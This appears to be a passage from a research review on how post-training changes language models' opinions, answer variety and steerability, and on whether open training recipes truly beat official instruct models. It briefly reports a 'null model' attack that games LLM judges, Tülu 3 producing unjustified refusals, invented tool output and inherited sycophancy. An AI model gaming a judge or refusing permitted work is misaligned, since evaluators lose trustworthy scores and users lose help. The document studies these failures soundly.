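This work builds on *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which measured opinions in free text. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using SFT followed by PPO, DPO or SimPO. At regular checkpoints, each model wrote five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the position in question, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and reported 92% agreement.

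SFT changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset, even though WildChat and Alpaca were both meant to teach general instruction following. WildChat consists of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, and about 72% of its relevant examples were neutral. Training on it raised the 3B Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 points, and almost all of that rise came in the first 9% of training. Alpaca consists of synthetic instructions, and 67% of its relevant examples were supportive. Training on it raised support by 15 points and neutrality by only 1.

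Bhatia and colleagues report that later training on two standard preference datasets changed models' stances little or not at all, but some of their figures show larger changes. On climate change, training on UltraFeedback raised support by 27 points with SimPO, 20 with PPO and 1 with DPO.

One explanation for the mostly small changes is that the chosen and rejected replies in standard datasets usually take similar stances. A test of this explanation used pairs of replies to 9,453 prompts, with one reply supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supporting reply was always the chosen one, DPO raised the 3B Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. When the opposing reply was the chosen one, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition.

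The ranking of the three methods depends partly on their settings, since PPO changed the model more when the researchers weakened its distance penalty. But the contrast between standard and synthetic pairs explains why DPO had such a large effect in the later study by Liu and colleagues, where every pair contrasted one group's answer with the other's. Preference training can change opinions strongly, but only if the answers in each pair differ consistently in opinion or in something related to it.

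### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

Post-training also makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. Karouzos and colleagues followed this process through 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. These comprised the base model, the SFT, DPO and final versions of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models, which went straight from base training to reinforcement learning. Each model wrote 16 replies to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. The researchers removed any written reasoning and compared the final answers with four measures:

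- Lexical variety is the number of distinct word sequences relative to the number expected by chance.
- Semantic variety is the average distance between the replies' embeddings, which represent their meaning.
- Logical variety depends on how often a classifier finds that two replies contradict each other.
- The Vendi score is the effective number of different replies, from 1 if all 16 have the same meaning to 16 if they are all unrelated.

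The table shows how semantic variety changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level.

| Path | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost 62% of the base model's variety during SFT and little afterwards, while Instruct also lost a large amount during DPO. The figure of −38 for Instruct's SFT stage is relative to the base model, but that stage started from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had only 38% of the base model's variety, and raised this to 62%. SFT therefore reduced variety with one dataset and restored some of it with another.

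Two reasoning models wrote the 2.3 million examples for Think, whereas the 2.2 million examples for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more teacher models for this reason. But the Instruct data also left out reasoning traces and added examples of tool use, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers. The effect of DPO also depended on earlier training, since Think had little variety left to lose by that stage. Data and stage both matter, and the experiment cannot fully separate their effects.

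The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety but solved only 50 to 61% of GSM8K problems on a single attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

Readers could easily overlook the loss of variety in meaning because the wording stayed varied. On a story-writing task, Think's lexical variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Across all tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, which means that 16 replies from a finished model were equivalent to fewer than two effectively different ones.

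Some of this loss is useful, because training removes wrong answers. To measure that part, the researchers repeated the comparison with correct answers only. On IFEval, 83% of the loss remained, compared with 57 to 64% on the mathematics tests and less than 10% on HumanEval. Think lost 78% of its semantic variety on contested questions, which have no correct answer to converge on. But its replies still often contradicted one another, so low semantic variety does not prove that the model expressed a single opinion.

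### The test with reasoning suppressed

Think's answers might be more alike because it writes out its reasoning first. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section, which made the model answer at once. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 points on HumanEval and a set of geometry problems, but semantic variety barely changed on most tasks. It rose most on story writing, by 0.046, far less than the 0.34 lost since base training.

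The loss of variety therefore lies in the trained parameters, and users cannot reverse it by switching the reasoning off. The test does not show which part of the training caused the loss. The test conditions also did not occur in training, which probably explains some of the drop in accuracy.

### Steering a model to another viewpoint

A model that gives one view by default can still be useful to people with other views if it argues for those views when instructed. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training weakens this ability, which they call steerability. They used two-option questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible. The questions covered six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each dimension, they trained two copies of a model, one towards each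 side.

They then tested the models in multiple-choice and free-text formats. A multiple-choice question counted as steerable only if the model followed instructions to take each side. For free text, another model rated the answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained or requested side. The table shows the average results for Llama 3.1 on questions kept out of training. The last column shows the effect of further SFT on questions that asked only which option matched a described viewpoint.

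| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After SFT on recognising viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Multiple choice: recognises both viewpoints | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Multiple choice: follows both instructions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Free text: leans to the trained side by default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text: follows instructions | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

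The model's default opinion also shifted in free text, even though training used only multiple-choice questions. It lost much less steerability there than in multiple choice. When the prompt asked for the untrained side, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the model still tended to argue for that side. In multiple choice, it almost always picked the trained side, whatever the instruction. It had probably learned a habit specific to two-option questions as well as a general leaning.

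By the same reasoning, the default leanings that Liu and colleagues found in multiple-choice tests probably also appear in conversation, but their results on how easily a prompt changes an answer may depend more on the multiple-choice format.

The further SFT restored steerability and mostly preserved the trained default, which suggests that developers can treat the two separately. However, its prompts were worded much like the steering prompts, which may have helped. The ratings also exclude about 13% of the free-text answers given after this training, because they were unusable.

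Reinforcement learning and DPO also reduced steerability in multiple choice, so no single stage is responsible. One-sided data caused the lean in default opinions, and stronger training reduced steerability more. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the default shifted almost completely at every setting of $\beta$, but steerability stayed above 80% when $\beta$ was 2 and fell below 25% when it was 0.05. A test of default opinions alone would not have shown this difference.

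### Habits from separate blocks of data

Developers usually assemble SFT data from separate datasets, each meant to teach one skill. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that models also learn accidental features of these datasets and treat them as cues. They built one tool to search for prompts that trigger inappropriate behaviour and another to trace that behaviour to the training data. Because the Tülu 3 data is public, they could identify likely sources for several of the model's habits.

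| Feature of the SFT data | Habit in Tülu 3 |
|---|---|
| About 250 examples correct false questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" | Denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod |
| The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset | Answers some formally worded language questions with code |
| 220 examples teach the model that the Allen Institute for AI made it | Sometimes names the institute as the maker of other companies' models |
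| "I hope it is correct" appears in the replies to 93% of two-part mathematics questions | Ends its own solutions to such questions with the phrase |
| In one mathematics dataset, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, a code for formulas, and 65% of replies use the software library sympy | Invents output from sympy, which it cannot run |

Some of these cues affect benchmark scores. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to mathematics questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used sympy 50% more often and its accuracy fell. They also restyled 1,500 reasoning questions to look like the data-extraction examples in Tülu 3's training data. Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while the accuracy of Qwen2 7B barely changed. A comparison of the two models could therefore depend on the format of the test questions.

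The search tool also found misplaced behaviour in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. When it searched for unjustified contradictions by Tülu 3, 85% of the prompts it returned produced one, and when it searched for unjustified refusals, 97% did. These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because the tool selects prompts that cause failures. Most failures still occurred when the prompts were reworded, typically in tens of per cent of replies.

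Small changes in a prompt's wording can reverse a model's answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, denied that 2+5=7 in all 20 trials when asked "Is 2+5=7?", but in none when asked "2+5=7?". Anthropic has not published the training data, so the source of this behaviour is unknown.

Retraining confirmed that Tülu 3's data caused two of its habits, denying true facts and using the phrase "I hope it is correct". Removing the corrections of false inventions, or adding examples that confirmed true ones, made models less likely to deny true facts, and they still rejected over 90% of the false claims. Models trained without the phrase never used it.

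### What later stages do to these habits

Murray and colleagues followed three other habits through Tülu 3's SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints: giving very short answers in Malay and Indonesian, writing code without an introduction after the words "Write a Python function", and using a particular layout for mathematics questions with a long preamble. DPO and RLVR strengthened the habits in some cases and weakened them in others, but did not generally remove them. The researchers found no rule that predicted the changes.

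The sympy habit also survived RLVR on mathematics. RLVR rewards correct final answers, so it discourages such a habit only when the invented output leads to a wrong answer. These habits therefore come from the SFT data, and later stages change their strength. The retraining experiments did not include the full DPO and RLVR stages, so they do not show whether corrected SFT data would have the same effect on a finished model.

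The main tests used a single message with no earlier conversation, so they probably overstate how often these habits appear in longer exchanges. Adding earlier turns made Tülu 3 less likely to deny true inventions, even when those turns contained ten examples of the assistant rejecting a false one. Anthropic's published system prompts also greatly reduced the failures found in its Claude models. Longer conversations may have other failures, which this study did not test for.

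## What it means to beat an official instruct model

Yu and colleagues report that their final LIONs models outscored the official instruct versions of Gemma-2b and Llama-3-8B on all four of their benchmarks. This would show that their open recipe is better than Google's or Meta's only if four things were true:

- Both recipes started from the same base model.
- The tests were fair to both finished models.
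- The developer was pursuing the same goal.
- The researchers know what caused the difference in scores.

As far as outsiders can tell, the LIONs models and the official ones started from the same base models. The other three conditions are much harder to establish.

### The final LIONs scores

Google trained its Gemma model with SFT and then an unpublished reinforcement learning algorithm. Meta used SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO for Llama 3. Neither company published its post-training data. The table also includes a Gemma model trained with the older Zephyr recipe. The Arena-Hard scores come from the standard version of the test.

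| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Open LLM Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b, official | 3.4 | 5.4 | 5.63 | 42.8 |
| Gemma-2b, Zephyr recipe | 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.13 | 46.9 |
| Gemma-2b, LIONs after SFT | 2.4 | 7.8 | 6.37 | 54.8 |
| Gemma-2b, LIONs final | 5.0 | 9.6 | 6.75 | 56.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, official | 20.6 | 22.9 | 8.00 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, LIONs after SFT | 11.3 | 17.9 | 7.58 | 68.7 |
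| Llama-3-8B, LIONs after offline DPO | 19.1 | 21.8 | 8.12 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, LIONs final | 22.0 | 26.8 | 8.19 | 71.4 |

After SFT alone, the LIONs version of Llama already matched Meta's on the leaderboard but scored little more than half as high on Arena-Hard. It overtook Meta's model on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 only in the last stage, which used on-policy pairs.

These results show that models trained on public data with published methods can match official scores using modest compute. SFT and offline DPO for the Llama model took 68 hours on four GPUs. But an open recipe does not guarantee a match. The Zephyr recipe also used SFT and DPO, and its Gemma model did worse than Google's on all three chat tests.

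"Match" is a safer word than "beat" for the Arena-Hard result on Llama. The 1.4-point lead is equivalent to 7 of the 500 prompts and is smaller than the standard error of each score, which is about 1.8 points.

The 3.9-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 is stronger evidence because it is larger and because AlpacaEval 2 was the only one of the four benchmarks that Yu and colleagues did not use while developing the recipe. They chose preference datasets by MT-Bench score and compared settings on the leaderboard and the modified Arena-Hard. They did most of this work on Gemma-2b, so the Llama results also test whether the recipe works on a second model.

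### Which tests produced the leaderboard lead

The leaderboard average combines six tests. The table shows the scores of the official and final LIONs models on each one.

| Test | Llama, official | Llama, LIONs | Lead | Gemma, official | Gemma, LIONs | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 61.86 | 63.99 | 2.13 | 43.60 | 53.75 | 10.15 |
| HellaSwag | 78.79 | 83.18 | 4.39 | 62.55 | 73.04 | 10.49 |
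| MMLU | 65.70 | 63.59 | −2.11 | 36.95 | 45.52 | 8.57 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.64 | 61.12 | 9.48 | 45.85 | 45.66 | −0.19 |
| WinoGrande | 75.30 | 76.72 | 1.42 | 61.80 | 64.40 | 2.60 |
| GSM8K | 75.13 | 79.91 | 4.78 | 10.99 | 53.53 | 42.54 |
| Average | 68.07 | 71.41 | 3.34 | 43.62 | 55.98 | 12.36 |

For Llama, TruthfulQA and GSM8K account for about 70% of the lead. On the other four tests the average lead is 1.5 points, and Meta's model is ahead on MMLU. For Gemma, GSM8K alone accounts for more than half of the lead.

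The official averages also differ between the paper's two tables. Google's model scores 42.75 in the main results and 43.62 in the detailed ones. This gap of almost a point is small compared with the Gemma lead.

The leaderboard's unfamiliar prompt formats may also have put the official models at a disadvantage. Google's Gemma instruct model scores about 3 points lower on average than its base model. It may have lost some ability in post-training, or it may perform poorly on prompts outside its usual chat format.

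### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, appear in the training data. A contaminated model can score well by remembering answers.

About a fifth of the LIONs SFT examples came from MetaMathQA, a dataset of questions rewritten from GSM8K and MATH. After SFT, the Gemma model's GSM8K score rose from 16.9% to 53.4%. Yu and colleagues say they used the latest versions of their SFT datasets to avoid contamination. Practice on similar questions is a legitimate way to teach arithmetic, but it prepares a model very well for GSM8K. Google may not have given its own instruct model similar practice.

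TruthfulQA is a more serious concern, because UltraFeedback takes some of its prompts from that test. The LIONs version of Llama was 2.6 points ahead of Meta's on TruthfulQA after SFT, before it had trained on any UltraFeedback pairs. Its lead grew by another 6.9 points during the two preference stages, and contamination could explain some or all of that gain. Without the gain, its lead on the leaderboard average would fall from 3.3 to 2.2 points.

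Developers who have the training data can search it for benchmark questions, though an automatic search also raises many false alarms. Xu and colleagues searched the Apertus 1.5 SFT data for word sequences shared with 595 benchmarks, then checked the matches by hand. In one multilingual dataset, the search flagged 9,114 examples, and about 71% of a hand-checked sample were real translations of benchmark questions. In the instruction-following data, most of the flagged examples shared only a form of instruction with IFEval.

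### Looking for contamination without the data

Nobody outside Meta or Google can search the official models' training data in this way. Outsiders can only look for signs in the finished model, such as an unusually high probability for the text of a test question.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how well this works. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of base training for OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They took 7,814 pairs of similar documents and added one from each pair, chosen by coin flip, to the training data. The institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order without the added documents, served as the control.

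Training on a document once raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average. In 85% of pairs, the inserted document gained more than its partner. But the gain was rarely enough to identify an individual document. With a threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen documents, the researchers caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones.

| Comparison model available to the investigator | Inserted documents caught, with 1% false alarms | Pairs needed to detect training on a collection |
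|---|---|---|
| Same run without the inserted documents | 3.8% | 13 |
| Same recipe with another data order | 3.7% | 14 |
| Checkpoint from before this training stage | 1.3% | 87 |

The last column gives the number of document pairs needed for an 80% chance of detection. A benchmark contains many questions, so these results are more encouraging for contamination checks than the low detection rates for single documents. Repetition also makes detection easier. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the detection rate for scientific papers rose from 6% after one copy to 79% after eight. Post-training left 89% of the average effect in place.

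Testing whether a model has trained on particular documents requires a close comparison model, which closed developers seldom release. It also requires unseen documents of the same kind, because training on some scientific papers made papers that were never in the training data more probable too. This shift was larger than the effect of training on a particular paper. Similarly, a model that had practised many school mathematics problems could look as if it had seen GSM8K.

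### Judges that reward length and style

A language model judged the answers on the three chat benchmarks, so the official and LIONs models could differ in how well their answers suited that judge. The best-known confound is answer length, which *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) describes as particularly persistent in preference-based tests.

In 2024, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues introduced a correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fit a regression that predicts whether the judge will prefer the tested model's reply. In simplified form:

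$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(q + \phi\, d)$$

Here $q$ covers the quality of the two models and the difficulty of the prompt, $d$ is the scaled difference in length, and $\phi$ is the effect of that difference. The corrected win rate sets $d$ to zero. For example, if $q = -1$ and the longer reply adds 0.5, the model wins 38% of the time before correction and 27% after it.

Yu and colleagues report a win rate corrected for reply length on AlpacaEval 2 but an uncorrected one on Arena-Hard. Their Llama model has a larger lead on AlpacaEval 2, so longer replies are unlikely to explain the whole result.

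Response length does not affect every judge-scored test equally. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), the correlation between length and score was at most 0.15. GPT-5 wrote two to four times as much as the specially trained models, but the extra text did not raise its scores.

Correcting for length does not remove other biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured style bias scores of 0.10 to 0.76 before any attempt to reduce the bias. It warns that this bias could penalise models trained on text with less markdown, the code for headings, bullet points and bold type. An official model that answers in plain paragraphs could lose to a rival with the same content and more formatting.

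*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested an extreme case, a "null model" that ignored every question and always returned the same text, designed to confuse the judge about which reply was which. It achieved a corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, the three chat tests that Yu and colleagues used. Ordinary training would not produce such a text, so the attack gives no reason to suspect LIONs. But it does show that a model can get a high score from a judge without giving useful answers.

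### When the judge also shaped the training data

GPT-4 models judged all three chat tests, and GPT-4 also played a large part in creating the LIONs training data. It wrote the replies in SlimOrca and helped create OrcaMath, two datasets that together make up about 30% of the SFT examples. It also ranked the replies in UltraFeedback and in Nectar, a preference dataset that Yu and colleagues added for their final models.

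*Preference Leakage* (2025) gives a name to the resulting risk. Leakage occurs when a judge gives a model inflated scores because the judge is related to the model that wrote its training data. The definition relies on a second judge, equally capable but unrelated to the data. If $S_J$ is the score from the related judge and $S_{J'}$ the score from the unrelated one, the leakage for replies $y$ is:

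$$\text{leakage} = \mathbb{E}[S_J(y)] - \mathbb{E}[S_{J'}(y)]$$

Leakage is hard to measure because the second judge must be as good as the first at recognising quality. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) makes a similar point, that a judge may prefer its own text because that text really is better. Likewise, training on GPT-4's replies could make the LIONs models more helpful as well as more like GPT-4.

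Judges from several unrelated model families could compare the LIONs and official replies to test for leakage. If the LIONs model led under every judge, leakage would be an unlikely explanation. Yu and colleagues did not run this test, and a small amount of leakage would be enough to explain a lead of 7 prompts on Arena-Hard.

### Models built for different goals

The developer of an official instruct model has to satisfy many users and avoid serious harm, while a research team can concentrate on a few benchmarks. If the developer accepted somewhat lower accuracy to make the model safer, a research model with higher accuracy was not necessarily trained with a better recipe.

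For their final models, Yu and colleagues added PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset of 83,400 comparisons labelled for harmlessness and helpfulness. But none of their four benchmarks measures safety, and they left a fuller safety evaluation to future work, so their results do not show whether the LIONs models refuse harmful requests as reliably as the official ones. Benchmark scores can rise while safety behaviour gets worse, as happened when Xu and colleagues repeated instruction examples late in base training.

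Much of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data for Apertus 1.5 serves goals that popular benchmarks don't measure. About 26% of its text SFT examples are multilingual, and another 15% are regional data, including Swiss German dialects and varieties of Romansh, a Swiss national language. Someone could probably beat the official model on Arena-Hard and GSM8K by fine-tuning the Apertus base model with English chat and mathematics in place of these examples, but the new model would be worse for many of the people Apertus is meant to serve.

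### Why the cause remains unknown

Even fair tests would not reveal the cause of the lead, because LIONs and Meta used different data as well as different methods. Using the leaderboard averages, the known results fill only two cells of this table:

| | Meta's data | Public LIONs data |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's method | 68.1 | Unknown |
| LIONs method | Unknown | 71.4 |

If Meta's method scored 71 with the public data, the data would explain almost the whole lead. If it scored only 68, the lead would come from the LIONs method, or from a combination of method and data. Outsiders cannot test Meta's method on the public data or the LIONs method on Meta's data, because they lack the detailed settings of Meta's method and the data itself.

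The LIONs experiments with packing, masking and preference data do not show why the LIONs model outperformed Meta's instruct model. They compare each choice only with an alternative that Yu and colleagues also ran. Meta may have packed its examples, masked the prompts and used far more preference pairs, in which case none of these choices would explain the gap.

### Open recipes that inherit undisclosed work

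Many papers improve on an official model by training it further. The new recipe then includes the official post-training, so a higher score cannot show that the official recipe was inferior. Li's comparisons in OXRL, for example, all started from Alibaba's instruct models.

A method that improves an official instruct model may not improve a base model. Raghavendra and colleagues found that DPO brought smaller base models little or no gain until they had gone through some SFT. The developer of an instruct checkpoint has already done this training, and nobody outside knows how much of it the new method needs. The new model can also keep behaviours from the checkpoint it started from. Liu and colleagues found that balanced DPO left a checkpoint's political leaning largely in place.

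Training on another model's replies creates a similar dependence. The LIONs data is public, but GPT-4 wrote or ranked much of it, and OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-4. The LIONs result therefore shows that models trained on public data can match the scores of official instruct models when a stronger closed model helped produce that data, but not that they could do so without its help.

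Fully open models also depend on teacher models. Xu and colleagues generated verified reasoning traces with models from the Kimi, Qwen, Gemma and MiniMax families. Anyone can read the traces, but not the data used to train the teachers.

Some inherited features are easy to see. In one multilingual dataset, Xu and colleagues found replies that still named EuroLLM, another model. Deleting the name was not enough, so they had other models write new replies. Searching for a name would not have revealed the sycophancy that Olmo 3 picked up from Qwen replies.

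### What full openness adds

Full openness lets other researchers hold inherited influences constant, though it does not remove them. Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 both make this possible. Xu and colleagues published the Apertus SFT mixture, the preference pairs and the larger pool of scored replies they built those pairs from. They also published a checkpoint after each main stage of post-training.

To test a new preference-tuning method, a researcher can start from the Apertus checkpoint saved after RLVR, use the same preference pairs as Apertus and change only the method. If the new model scores higher than the official one across several seeds, the method is the likely cause. This experiment isn't possible with Llama 3 or Gemma because their developers released only the base and final models.

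K2-Horizon is a newer example, a family of six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of the university MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI (2026) announced in September that every model came with its weights, code, training data and methodology. But at first, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the download page for the largest model, listed only the final checkpoint as released, with the data, training code and earlier checkpoints listed as coming later.

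The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), followed in November. By then IFM had released 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, and logs from 58 training runs. Four of the models share one base-training corpus of 22 trillion tokens, which allows controlled comparisons of model size and architecture.

The published datasets cover only the first phase of base training. For the later phase and for post-training, IFM released the programs that built the data and says others can regenerate it. This is a significant gap for comparing post-training recipes, since SFT for the largest model used 330 billion tokens. Language models usually sample their replies at random, so a regenerated dataset would not be identical. A difference in scores could then come from the new data as well as the change under study.

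Comparisons can also be unfair even when the training data is open. IFM's *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF*, the page for the 7B model, compares the model's score on BrowseComp, a web research test, with other models' scores, but warns that those scores may come from different evaluation software. In the technical report, two of the benchmark scores for the 3.7B and 7B models come from later checkpoints than the rest. IFM had trained these later checkpoints further to stop repetitive loops.

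### Repeating the OLMo 2 recipe

Banaei and colleagues also show how hard it is to reproduce a recipe exactly, even with one of the most open models available. After their experiment on base training, they put their model through the official post-training for OLMo 2 1B (SFT, DPO and two stages of RLVR) and found several gaps and mismatches in the public record.

| Stage | What was missing or inconsistent |
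|---|---|
| End of base training | The settings file gives 0.00001 for the weight of one loss term, but the code ignores it and uses 0.0001 |
| SFT | The institute's logged run started from a checkpoint that is not public |
| SFT | The logged run added up the token losses, but the default in the code version used for the reproduction averages them |
| RLVR | The logged settings and the code version are not public |
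| RLVR | The experiment names give learning rates of 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷, but the published commands use 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The two rates in the experiment names are 1.4 and 1.8 times the rate in the commands. The names may be out of date, or the released model may have trained at rates that aren't in the commands. Banaei and colleagues used the rate in the commands. Their DPO settings matched the institute's logs except for the starting model and a few names and file locations.

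These gaps would matter if someone repeated the recipe with one change and compared the result with the institute's released instruct model. A higher score could come from the change, or from a different learning rate, way of combining losses or starting checkpoint. Banaei and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own baseline instead of using the released model. They put both versions of the base model through the same post-training, with the same data, order and seeds, so any error in their copy of the recipe affected both models.

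The mismatches were discovered only because the institute had published so much. Similar errors may exist in the records for Llama 3 and Gemma, but nobody outside Meta and Google could find them.

### What a fair comparison would require

For others to test a claim that one recipe is better than another, both developers would need to disclose more than weights and a description of the stages:

| Disclosure | What others could then check |
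|---|---|
| The exact checkpoint at the start of each stage, and how the developer chose the final one | Whether both recipes had the same starting point |
| The data for each stage in training order, with the person or model that wrote and ranked each reply | Contamination, shared teachers and links to the judge |
| The settings that the software logged during the run, and the exact version of the code | Whether the published recipe is the one that produced the model |
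| The number of runs the developer tried, and the tests used to choose between them | Whether one recipe had more tuning or had trained towards the test |
| The model's intended uses and its results on safety, languages and other goals | Whether a higher score came at the expense of something the benchmark omits |
| All the test prompts and replies, with the chat template and sampling settings | Whether the result holds with another judge or answer format |

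The third row includes logs because a settings file records only what a developer intended. In the OLMo 2 case, the code did something different from what the file specified. The fourth row covers information that even fully open releases often leave out. A recipe that won after 200 trial runs may be ahead because of those runs, and a rival recipe given as many might have done as well.

Some developers cannot publish their data because of privacy or licensing. They could still run the missing comparisons by training their base model with their own method on the public data and with the open method on their private data, using several seeds for each. Publishing the scores would show how much of the gap came from the data and how much from the method, without releasing any private examples.
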